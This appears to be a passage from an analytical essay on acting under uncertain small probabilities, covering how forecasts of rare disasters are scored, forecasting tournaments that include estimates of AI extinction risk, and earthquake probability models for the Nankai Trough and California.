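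The same applies to an evacuation based on a contested earthquake forecast. Shopkeepers lose their income, hospital patients face a dangerous journey, and the mayor can tell them little more than that a panel of experts weighted its models in a certain way.

But many standing measures are compulsory too. A building code forces owners to pay every year because of a probability that some reasonable people reject. The government also owes a justification to the people who would die in an unstrengthened building or an unevacuated city. If credible estimates run from 1 to 3 percent and the threshold for acting is 2 percent, a government that does nothing has chosen the lower estimates over the higher ones.

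The argument therefore gives no reason to treat preparation differently from triggered decisions. It works better as a test of whether a measure is worthwhile at the lowest credible probability. If it is, officials can justify the measure to the most sceptical reasonable person who has to pay for it, using that person's own probability estimate. If not, they need another justification, such as a threshold that the public debated and accepted when no disaster threatened.

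### Preparing is also a decision

Money spent preparing for earthquakes can't be spent preparing for floods. Suppose a city can afford only one project. Strengthening its schools would prevent a loss of 100 in an earthquake, and a flood wall at the same price would prevent a loss of 60 in a flood. Strengthening the schools is the better choice if the earthquake is more than 0.6 times as likely as the flood. If the flood has a 1 percent chance each year and the earthquake has a chance of 1 to 3 percent, strengthening the schools is better across that whole range. If the flood's chance might be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent, either project could be better.

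Stark's budget-first method helps here because the city needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. If forecasters exaggerate both by the same factor, the ranking does not change. But earthquake and flood experts use different data and models, so there is little reason to expect their errors to match. The method also does not explain why the budget should be $10 million rather than $1 million or $100 million.

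Goodwin and Wright quote research on crisis management which found that the best-prepared organisations plan for a varied set of crises, including ones that seem improbable, because a crisis nobody has thought about does more damage. But they say researchers have not worked out whether preparing for every possible crisis is worth the cost, or how managers should rank crises.

People who refuse to use probabilities still act as if they had some. A city that pays 1 a year to avoid a loss of 200 is acting as if the yearly probability of that loss is at least 0.5 percent. If it refuses to pay 4, it is acting as if the probability is below 2 percent. A city that spends nothing on a danger may be treating its probability as zero. *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) makes this point about pandemics. Virologists had given each new decade a small probability of a novel pandemic.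 The worst mistake would be to give zero probability to a resulting global economic disruption, because then nobody would plan for it.

Critics of forecasting sometimes say that it takes money and attention away from preparation. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* (MacGillivray, 2020) reviews the historical evidence. China began an earthquake prediction programme in 1966, and its leaders saw prediction as faster and cheaper than improving buildings. The government shifted decisively towards reducing risk only after it failed to foresee the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008. In Japan, a 1978 law required the Meteorological Agency to watch for signs of one expected earthquake. The country also invested heavily in strengthening its buildings, so the programme probably did little harm, though it may have drawn attention away from other regions.

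This evidence is about predicting earthquakes days ahead, which few seismologists now think possible, not about thirty-year probabilities. Forecasting takes money from preparation only if the same budget funds both. In the United States, developers pay to meet the building code, and different parts of the National Science Foundation fund earthquake prediction and safer buildings.

MacGillivray draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Stark. He would keep the published hazard probabilities but treat them as conditional on what forecasters know, and he wants forecasters to tell officials how strong that knowledge is and how much they expect new data to change the figures. He also favours formal decision analysis even under deep uncertainty, because it requires people to state their values and trade-offs openly. That seems better than ignoring a poorly supported probability, at least when the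 choice depends on it.

Permanent defences can depend on a poorly supported estimate as much as an evacuation can. MacGillivray cites the flawed safety measures at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant as an example of what happens when people don't fully account for uncertainty. The plant had tsunami defences, but the waves in 2011 were much higher than its designers had allowed for.

### Price and reversibility

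The table applies the same test to four invented measures. The first two use the yearly figures from the example with a loss of 200. The other two use the alert and evacuation thresholds worked out earlier, with credible estimates of 0.3 to 1 percent for the coming days.

| Measure | Kind | Threshold | Credible estimates | Do the estimates settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing boilers and shelves | Preparation | 0.5 percent | 1 to 3 percent | Yes, do it |
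| Rebuilding a hospital | Preparation | 2 percent | 1 to 3 percent | No |
| Putting emergency services on alert | Triggered | 0.2 percent | 0.3 to 1 percent | Yes, do it |
| Evacuating the city | Triggered | 2 percent | 0.3 to 1 percent | Yes, don't |

Emergency services can't stay on alert all year, so they need a probability estimate to know when the danger has risen. A rough estimate is enough, since even the lowest one is above the threshold for an alert. The estimates differ by more than a factor of three, but they all lead to the same decision about evacuation. They would no longer do so if new tremors raised the range to between 1 and 5 percent. The hospital is a form of preparation, but whether it is worth the money depends on which expert is right. At 4 a year, it costs 200 over fifty years, as much as the loss it would prevent in one disaster.

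The useful distinction is therefore between choices that depend on which credible estimate is used and choices that don't. Many cheap standing measures don't, so the original claim is a fair rule of thumb, but it goes wrong for expensive preparation and for cheap emergency action.

When a choice does depend on the number, it matters whether people can reverse it. Suppose a city can get the same protection either by signing a binding twenty-year contract at 4 a year or by paying 4 a year with the right to stop at any time. After five years, the city learns from research whether the true probability is 1 or 3 percent. If it is 3 percent, the city keeps the protection and gains 40 over the twenty years either way. If it is 1 percent, the city loses 40 under the binding contract but only 10 if it can stop then. The flexible arrangement is never worse, however likely each result is. It would also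 be worth a somewhat higher price, but how much higher depends on those likelihoods.

The same figures show when better forecasts are worth buying. If 1 and 3 percent are equally likely, the measure that costs 4 a year gains nothing on average. A city that knew which was right would buy it only at 3 percent and gain 2 a year half the time, so knowing is worth 1 a year on average. For the measure that costs 1, knowing is worth nothing, because the city should buy it either way.

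## Whether a good record on common events vouches for rare ones

A city that wants to know which expert has the right probability for a disaster can wait and count disasters, or it can check each expert's record on more common events. Counting takes a very long time. Suppose one model gives a disaster a 1 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent. The probability of a century without the disaster is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, under the first model and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.90, under the second. Such a century therefore favours the second model by only about 2.5 to 1, and someone who started out thinking the two models equally likely would now be 71 percent sure of the second.

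It would take about 330 years without a disaster to favour a model with a 0.1 percent annual chance over one with a 1 percent chance by 20 to 1. A century with one disaster would favour the 1 percent model by only about 4 to 1, even though the two models differ tenfold. Pooling many independent sites, as Marzocchi does for earthquake shaking, provides evidence faster. But a pandemic or a nuclear war could affect the whole world at once, leaving no independent sites to pool.

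People who want to use a small probability usually point to the forecaster's record on other questions, as Tetlock did with his set of "allegedly unique" events. A good record gives some reason to trust the forecaster's next forecast of 60 percent, but it is much less clear that it gives any reason to trust one of 0.1 percent.

### What an average score can miss

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a good forecasting record is almost no evidence that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster,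 and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 percent chance of a better average score.

The answer is on the order of a trillion with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

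The numbers are so large because G rarely makes a mistake and the mistakes are small. If G's floor is ε, only a share ε of events fall below it, here one in a hundred. On those events, G's Brier score is worse than F's by about ε²/3 on average, so over all events the gap is about ε³/3, or 0.0000003. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts varies by about √(0.1/*N*) by chance. For the gap to stand out, *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁶. The gap in the logarithmic score is larger, on the order of ε², so the *N* needed is only about 1/ε⁴.

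Much of this depends on the assumption that F and G forecast different events, so F's tiny advantage has to be detectable despite the luck in two separate sets of outcomes. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would matter, the ones where G said 1 percent because the true probability was lower. About 10 of those 1,000 events would happen if G were right, but about 5 actually would.

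In the experiment, G also exaggerates by less than one percentage point, and usually by a modest factor. Suppose G said 1 percent about events that really had a one-in-a-million chance. After 300 such events, probably none would have happened. If 1 percent had been right, the chance of that would have been only 5 percent. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimate undetectable. It barely changes an average score, but an evaluator can find it by collecting the lowest forecasts and counting how many of those events happened.

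An evaluator needs many forecasts to check small probabilities. When none of *n* events has happened, the evaluator can rule out a shared probability above roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent level. Ruling out 1 percent takes about 300 events, 0.1 percent takes 3,000 and one in a million takes 3 million. The events also have to be comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would give that forecast much weight, however good the record. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is about as far as an alien landing from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.

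They add that under scoring rules, a forecaster who is too high on a rare event loses almost nothing, while one who is too low can lose a great deal. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Their best forecast under either score is the average, about 0.5 percent, which is half the high figure and fifty times the low one. That is the right forecast given those beliefs, so the score isn't flawed. But a forecast of 0.5 percent may come from someone who thinks the risk is quite possibly negligible.

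### Scoring only the disasters

Most people judge a disaster forecast only after a disaster. An earthquake at L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers praised the few economists who had predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use both cases to show what goes wrong when people check forecasts only against extreme events.

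If forecasters know they will be scored only when a disaster happens, they do best by always forecasting 100 percent. Their Brier score for each disaster is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability they gave it and lower scores are better. An honest forecaster who gave the disaster 5 percent will score much worse, even if 5 percent was the right probability.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know and a part that nobody could. The unknowable part made up two-thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster always forecast the knowable part. A second forecaster knew nothing about individual cases and always forecast the overall average. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, although only 5 percent of outcomes were above 1.64.

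| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Overall average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks like the best when only extreme outcomes count. This effect disappears when enough of the outcome is predictable, because the perfect forecaster then gets the extremes right too. The effect is therefore a much bigger danger for earthquakes than for asteroids.

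Evaluations can mislead even when forecasters are honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its sales forecast was good. The forecast will nearly always look too low on such days, even if it is well calibrated over the year, because the shop chose the days by their outcome.

The remedy is to sort cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, as a calibration check does. This also counts the warnings that people forgot because nothing happened. Evaluators who care mainly about extremes can also use a weighted score. For every case, including quiet ones, it compares the probability the forecaster gave of passing each high level with whether the outcome passed it. Lower scores are better, and in the simulation the extremist scored 0.575 and the perfect forecaster 0.018.

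But the forecaster who knew only the overall average scored 0.019. The weighted score does not reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk of disaster, but it barely separates one who knows everything knowable from one who knows nothing about the particular case. Lerch and colleagues also found in simulations that tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecaster than tests using the plain logarithmic score, so a good scoring rule cannot make up for having few extreme events.

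### Tetlock's tournaments

The best evidence that people can forecast one-off events comes from tournaments run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of Tetlock's team, which won both years. Participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012, and could change them until the question closed. About 2,200 people started the first year. The team randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, see other people's forecasts, work in a team or use a prediction market.

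About 45 minutes of training in probability improved accuracy for the rest of the year, and teams did better than people working alone. The researchers then put the top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in groups of twelve. In the second year, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have slipped back. The Brier scores below are for the second year. They add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2, and someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

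| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that gains in accuracy held up over four years, more than 500 events and over a million forecasts. The best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60 percent. This is strong evidence against the view that judgments about unrepeatable events are all equally worthless.

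A good record on common events is weaker evidence about disasters. The superforecasters' questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, while the Bay Area forecast covers thirty years. The forecasters' accuracy fell when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10 percent, so Mellers and colleagues conclude that they could reliably tell apart at least 12 levels of probability. That precision is impressive, but if the 12 levels are equally spaced, 1 percent and 0.1 percent both fall in the lowest.

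The combining method raises a further doubt. The team averages the forecasters' odds and then, because a group often knows more than its average forecast reflects, raises the result to a power estimated from the data. With a power of 2, for example, an average of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, and an average of 2 percent becomes 0.04 percent, about fifty times lower. If the team sets the power mostly from questions with mid-range forecasts, a good score on those questions is very weak evidence of whether 2 or 0.04 percent is nearer the truth.

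In the summer of 2026, AI forecasters roughly tied with a team of ten professionals on Metaculus questions (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), but all of those questions resolved within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. The human tournaments did not settle this either.

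### Forecasts near zero

Much larger collections of forecasts now exist, and they should contain more small probabilities. A team at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms in 12 subject areas. On average the forecasts were well calibrated, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But Avi Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), on the Hebrew science site Hayadan, reports that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. War is the subject that most resembles a disaster, so the overall average is the wrong figure to rely on for disasters.

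*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The gap between price and true frequency varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trades, so users can't treat every 5-cent price as a 5 percent chance. A commentary by Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that events that superforecasters or Polymarket give less than a 20 percent chance almost never happen. If so, low forecasts tend to be too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

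The prediction-market company Hypermind has checked its own record by grouping forecasts into ranges as narrow as one percentage point. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets over 12 years and finds that, with five-point ranges, the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened is less than one point. An error of one point hardly matters for a forecast of 40 percent, but an error that small could hide a tenfold mistake about a disaster, because 1 percent and 0.1 percent are only 0.9 points apart.

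The way researchers collect data can also affect how accurate forecasts near zero appear. A question about whether a city will have a great earthquake before 2040 can close early only if the earthquake happens, so questions that have already closed will include too many where the event occurred. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Including just 35 events that had happened before their scheduled closing date raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. A shift of that size near zero would make a perfectly calibrated 1 percent look like 2.5 percent.

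These results support trust in forecasts that give mid-range probabilities to events within months, and perhaps a year or two. None of them can show whether a forecaster who gives a disaster a 1 percent chance should have said 0.1 percent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, to forecast the disasters themselves. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they spent four months forecasting and arguing in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

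Estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 varied widely, even within each group:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

Estimates of the risk that AI wipes out humanity differ by a factor of at least 100 between an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The two groups hardly differed on more familiar kinds of pandemics, with both expecting about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. Forecasters have a record of past outbreaks to count, but no record of AI causing human extinction.

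After months of argument, the organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that participants lacked shared evidence that could change their minds, which seems right. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, by contrast, a few nights of observations had settled the matter.

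The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will forecast. This has worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that the truth is their best clue to what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort does this for the risk of extinction from AI. They also point out that the published medians now make it easier for future forecasters to guess one another's answers, so a later tournament might show more agreement without any new evidence.

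Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend.

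That last result is awkward for anyone who wants to pick a disaster forecaster by short-term scores. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always forecasts no change would score well every year until the disaster came, and it would never give any warning.

The forecasters' best-known mistakes were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Alexander lists a later example, in which top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics'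 Millennium Problems in 2026.

Questions with startling answers are a poor reason to trust the experts' 3 percent for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, because selecting questions that way repeats the forecaster's dilemma. On clean energy, the experts missed by more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did equally well.

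The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The scores so far are therefore no reason to prefer one long-term estimate over another, though they don't show that the estimates are wrong. The next group of questions closes in 2030.

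### What numbers are good for without a score

Supporters of such forecasts reply that the alternative to a doubtful number is usually a vague word, which is worse. Mellers and colleagues cite the US plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The military chiefs thought its chance of success was about 30 percent but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean a higher one.

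Numbers also make a disagreement precise enough to work on. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe one chance in a million this century. She also gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it gives at least one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. She has to change at least one of the three figures, and nobody could have shown her that if she had only said "very unlikely".

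Suppose that a more worried colleague gives the cyberattack an 80 percent chance. If it happens, the evidence favours his view of AI over hers by 80 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours hers by about 5 to 1. One well-chosen, dated question can provide more evidence than three centuries of waiting for the catastrophe. It also makes both of them accountable, because their forecasts are on record, along with the dates they changed. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion.

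Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones are worth making, because the questions close soon enough to show who has skill. But they object to governments restricting people on the basis of the extinction figure, because they think such restrictions can't be justified to the people who bear them. The cyberattack question doesn't remove that objection, because it tests only what the two forecasters believe about cyberattacks. The probability that a cyberattack leads to a catastrophe, which she puts at one in a thousand, is still a guess that nobody has scored.

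## Earthquakes: models tested on small shocks and used for great ones

California has an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more about once a week, and one of magnitude 8 perhaps once in two centuries. Seismologists can therefore score forecasts of small earthquakes thoroughly, but they have almost no outcomes for scoring forecasts of great ones, which are what governments mostly want to know about.

### From past gaps to a thirty-year chance

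To estimate the probability that a particular fault will break, seismologists usually start with the dates of its past earthquakes. They choose a recurrence model, which is a curve describing how the gaps between earthquakes vary around their average, and then allow for the time the fault has already been quiet. If *F*(*t*) is the share of gaps shorter than *t* years, and *T* years have passed since the last earthquake, the chance of one in the next thirty years is

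[*F*(*T* + 30) − *F*(*T*)] / [1 − *F*(*T*)]

Dividing by 1 − *F*(*T*) leaves out the gaps that the quiet years have already ruled out.

The Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee generally uses the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, which treats strain on a fault as rising steadily, with random jolts up and down, until it reaches a breaking level. For a fault whose gaps between earthquakes average 114 years and typically differ from that average by 24 percent, the model implies that about 8 percent of gaps last less than 80 years and 49 percent last less than 110. So if the fault has been quiet for 80 years, the chance of an earthquake in the next thirty is about 44 percent. Just after an earthquake, the thirty-year chance would be close to zero. If earthquakes came at random at the same average rate, the chance would be 23 percent at any time.

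### Two figures for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough lies off Japan's south coast, where one plate slides beneath another. It has produced at least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 since the year 684, according to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The last was in 1946. The committee put the chance of another within thirty years at 60 to 70 percent in 2013, and had raised it to about 80 percent by January 2025. In September 2025, it changed the figure to "approximately 60-90% or higher" and added a second, "20-50%", the first time it had given two probabilities for the same earthquake.

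The higher figure is based on the assumption that a bigger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one takes longer to arrive. Seismologists call this the time-predictable model. The evidence comes from Murotsu, a small harbour whose floor jumps upwards in each great earthquake. Records put the uplift at about 1.8 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. The uplift in 1854 was about 1.2 metres, and the gap was 92 years. Both cases imply that strain builds up at 12 or 13 millimetres of uplift a year. At 13 millimetres a year, the 1946 uplift of about 1.15 metres would take some 88 years to build up again, so the next earthquake would be due around 2035.

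The lower figure comes from applying the BPT model to the dates alone, without the harbour data, as the committee does for other faults. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters, assuming the trough has been quiet for 80 years, as it will have been in December 2026.

| Source of the average gap | Average gap | Chance of an earthquake in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Murotsu uplift in 1946 | 88 years | 76 percent |
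| The three gaps since 1605 | 114 years | 44 percent |
| All eight gaps since 684 | 158 years | 18 percent |

The first two rows assume a scatter of 24 percent, and the last uses the full list's wider scatter of about 39 percent. Some early gaps lasted over 200 years, perhaps because chroniclers missed earthquakes. The committee did not make these calculations, but the results are close to its two ranges.

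Critics had complained that the committee ignored errors in the harbour measurements, and that using a special model only for the Nankai Trough inflated its probability. The errors matter because, at 13 millimetres a year, a mistake of 20 centimetres in the 1946 uplift moves the expected date by about 15 years. If the true uplift was 1.35 metres, the 76 percent in the table falls to about 58 percent. The committee's new higher range allows for such errors, which is partly why it is so wide. Both of its models are based on little data, since three uplifts give only two completed gaps.

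The committee said it could not determine which model was scientifically better, but it advised people to emphasise the higher figure, on the principle of "act when in doubt". It placed both figures in Rank III, its top danger class for offshore earthquakes, although that class starts at 26 percent and the lower range starts at 20 percent.

Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing" for citizens, according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that the wider range would make people take less care. Officials in Wakayama said they couldn't predict how residents would react. Those in Kochi, the prefecture that contains Murotsu, expected to focus on the higher figure.

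A single figure would have hidden a real disagreement, though the mayors' complaint is understandable. The advice to stress the higher figure is harder to defend as science. MacGillivray argues that judgments about how cautious to be belong in the analysis of the decision, where people can see them, rather than in hazard estimates. The committee did state its reason openly. Anyone comparing the Nankai Trough with another fault should use the 20 to 50 percent estimate, because it comes from the method the committee uses elsewhere.

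For much of the preparation, the choice of model makes no difference. Spread evenly over thirty years, 20 percent is about 0.7 percent a year and 90 percent is about 7.4 percent. A tsunami shelter that pays for itself at 0.5 percent a year is worth building under either model. If moving a whole town uphill paid for itself only at 4 percent a year, it would be worthwhile at a thirty-year probability of 90 percent but not at 50. The government aims to cut the worst-case death toll, which it puts at 298,000, by 80 percent in ten years. It can choose many of the measures without settling which model is right, but probably not all.

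### A regular fault that was late

The best-known test of a recurrence model took place at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In the mid-1980s, USGS seismologists forecast that the next would come around 1988, with a 95 percent chance that it would happen by 1993. USGS installed many instruments in the area to record the earthquake, which came in September 2004.

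The forecasters had treated the 1934 earthquake as an exception to the pattern because it came about ten years early. The other five dates lie close to a straight line, but the gaps between all six earthquakes are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which is not very regular. A simple bell-curve calculation that uses all five gaps, and allows for there being only five, gives about a 55 percent chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 and about an 8 percent chance that the wait would last until September 2004. The published calculation made so long a wait much less likely.

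The 2004 Parkfield earthquake partly supported the idea of repeating earthquakes. It broke much the same stretch of fault as the 1966 earthquake, though it started from the opposite end, and had about the expected magnitude, 6.0. The forecasters were roughly right about the place and size but far too sure about the timing. The Nankai forecast is based on only a few more past earthquake dates than the Parkfield one.

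### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

Forecasts for the next day are much easier to test. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* describes how the organisers kept the test fair. Research groups submitted their code to a testing centre, which ran it every day without their involvement. Each forecast used only earthquakes that had already happened, and the groups could not adjust their models afterwards.

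Most of the models use the fact that earthquakes set off other earthquakes. They start with a background rate for each part of California, raise it near recent shocks and let it decay as the days pass. Each model's forecast was an expected number of earthquakes for each small square of a map and each narrow range of magnitude. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results. It concentrates on 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, and 597 such earthquakes occurred.

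| What the forecast covered | Models consistent with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Total number of earthquakes | 20 of 21 |
| Where they happened | 15 of 21 |
| How large they were | 20 of 21 |

The result for the total number of earthquakes is weaker than it looks. Only two of the models pass a test that assumes earthquakes occur independently. Earthquakes cluster, so their totals vary much more than that assumption allows, and Bayona and colleagues reasonably also used a test with a wider margin. However, that margin is wide enough to pass a model that overestimated the rate by about 44 percent. Nine of the 21 models came within 20 percent of the true total. One of the best forecast about 254 earthquakes in its region, which had 246.

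The models also did better than a map that never changes. In the last two years of the test, the best models assigned the outcomes, on average, between six and seven times the probability that a good fixed map did, for each square that had an earthquake. During a swarm of small earthquakes near Brawley in 2012, their advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days of the largest shocks: a magnitude 6.5 off northern California and a magnitude 7.2 near the Mexican border in 2010, the Brawley swarm, and a magnitude 6.8 in 2014. The forecasts came out at midnight, before the main shock, and these models give a large earthquake a low probability unless the area is already very active. After the 2010 earthquake near the border, the models continued to forecast too few shocks for the first two days, when rescuers would most have needed a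 good forecast. In the two weeks after the other large shocks, more than 80 percent of the models matched the daily counts.

### From magnitude 4 to magnitude 8

Bayona and colleagues think these results support using such models for public forecasts. The case is strong for moderate aftershocks. Whether it extends to great earthquakes depends on how much we could have learned about them from the test.

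Earthquakes usually become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so about 60 of the 597 earthquakes should reach 4.95, six should reach 5.95, 0.6 should reach 6.95 and only 0.06 should reach 7.95. The largest in the test was magnitude 7.2. If a rival model had put the rate of magnitude 8 earthquakes ten times higher, at 0.6 over the eleven years, the chance of having none would have been 55 percent, compared with 94 percent at the standard rate. The absence of one is therefore hardly evidence against the rival model, and the extra half an earthquake would be too small to notice in a total of 597. It would take about sixty years without a magnitude 8 earthquake to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

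The argument for trusting the models anyway is that a great earthquake may be a small one that kept going. If so, the frequency of great earthquakes can be extrapolated from the count of small ones, and a good record at magnitude 4 is some evidence of how well the models work at magnitude 8. MacGillivray thinks the Californian results should convince anyone who accepts this view to trust the models, but he reports that seismologists are split on whether the view is right.

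In worldwide counts, earthquakes follow the tenfold rule up to about magnitude 7.7 and then become rarer than it predicts. The total energy released would otherwise be infinite. Any one region has too few great earthquakes to show where the falling-off begins, and guessing wrong can do great harm. Official Japanese forecasts had set a maximum of about magnitude 8 for the area where the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck in 2011.

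By contrast, Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026) argue in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that the standard models add up the effects of past shocks one by one, whereas a great earthquake may grow out of many parts of a fault system acting together. A model could therefore be right about small earthquakes and wrong about great ones. Averaging several such models would not help, because the spread between them shows how much the modellers disagree, and all of them could be far from the truth.

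As a remedy, Zaccagnino and Sornette propose scoring each model from 0 to 1 on several physical criteria, such as agreement with satellite measurements of how the ground is deforming, and calculating its distance from a perfect score. That distance can be the average shortfall, the worst shortfall or something in between. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three equally weighted criteria has an average shortfall of 0.33 but a worst shortfall of 0.7. They recommend reporting several of these distances.

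Such checks are useful, and the USGS working group made one in 1999 when it discarded ruptures that didn't fit the motion of the plates. But they also want to weight forecasting errors by seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size that grows about 32-fold with each step in magnitude. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake has about 60,000 times the moment of a magnitude 4. In the Californian test, the score would then depend mostly on one earthquake near the Mexican border. It would be more relevant to great earthquakes but would give almost no weight to most of the evidence that made the test worth running.

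### The dispute over hazard maps

The shaking maps behind building codes combine the estimated rates of earthquakes on all nearby faults with formulas for how shaking fades with distance. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, the American geophysicists Seth Stein and Mian Liu and their Tokyo colleague Robert Geller argued that such maps often fail. That earthquake and the destructive ones in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 all struck places that the maps showed as relatively safe. They blamed earthquake records that were too short to show where great earthquakes occur, so mapmakers filled the gaps with preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to publish the uncertainties and to test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

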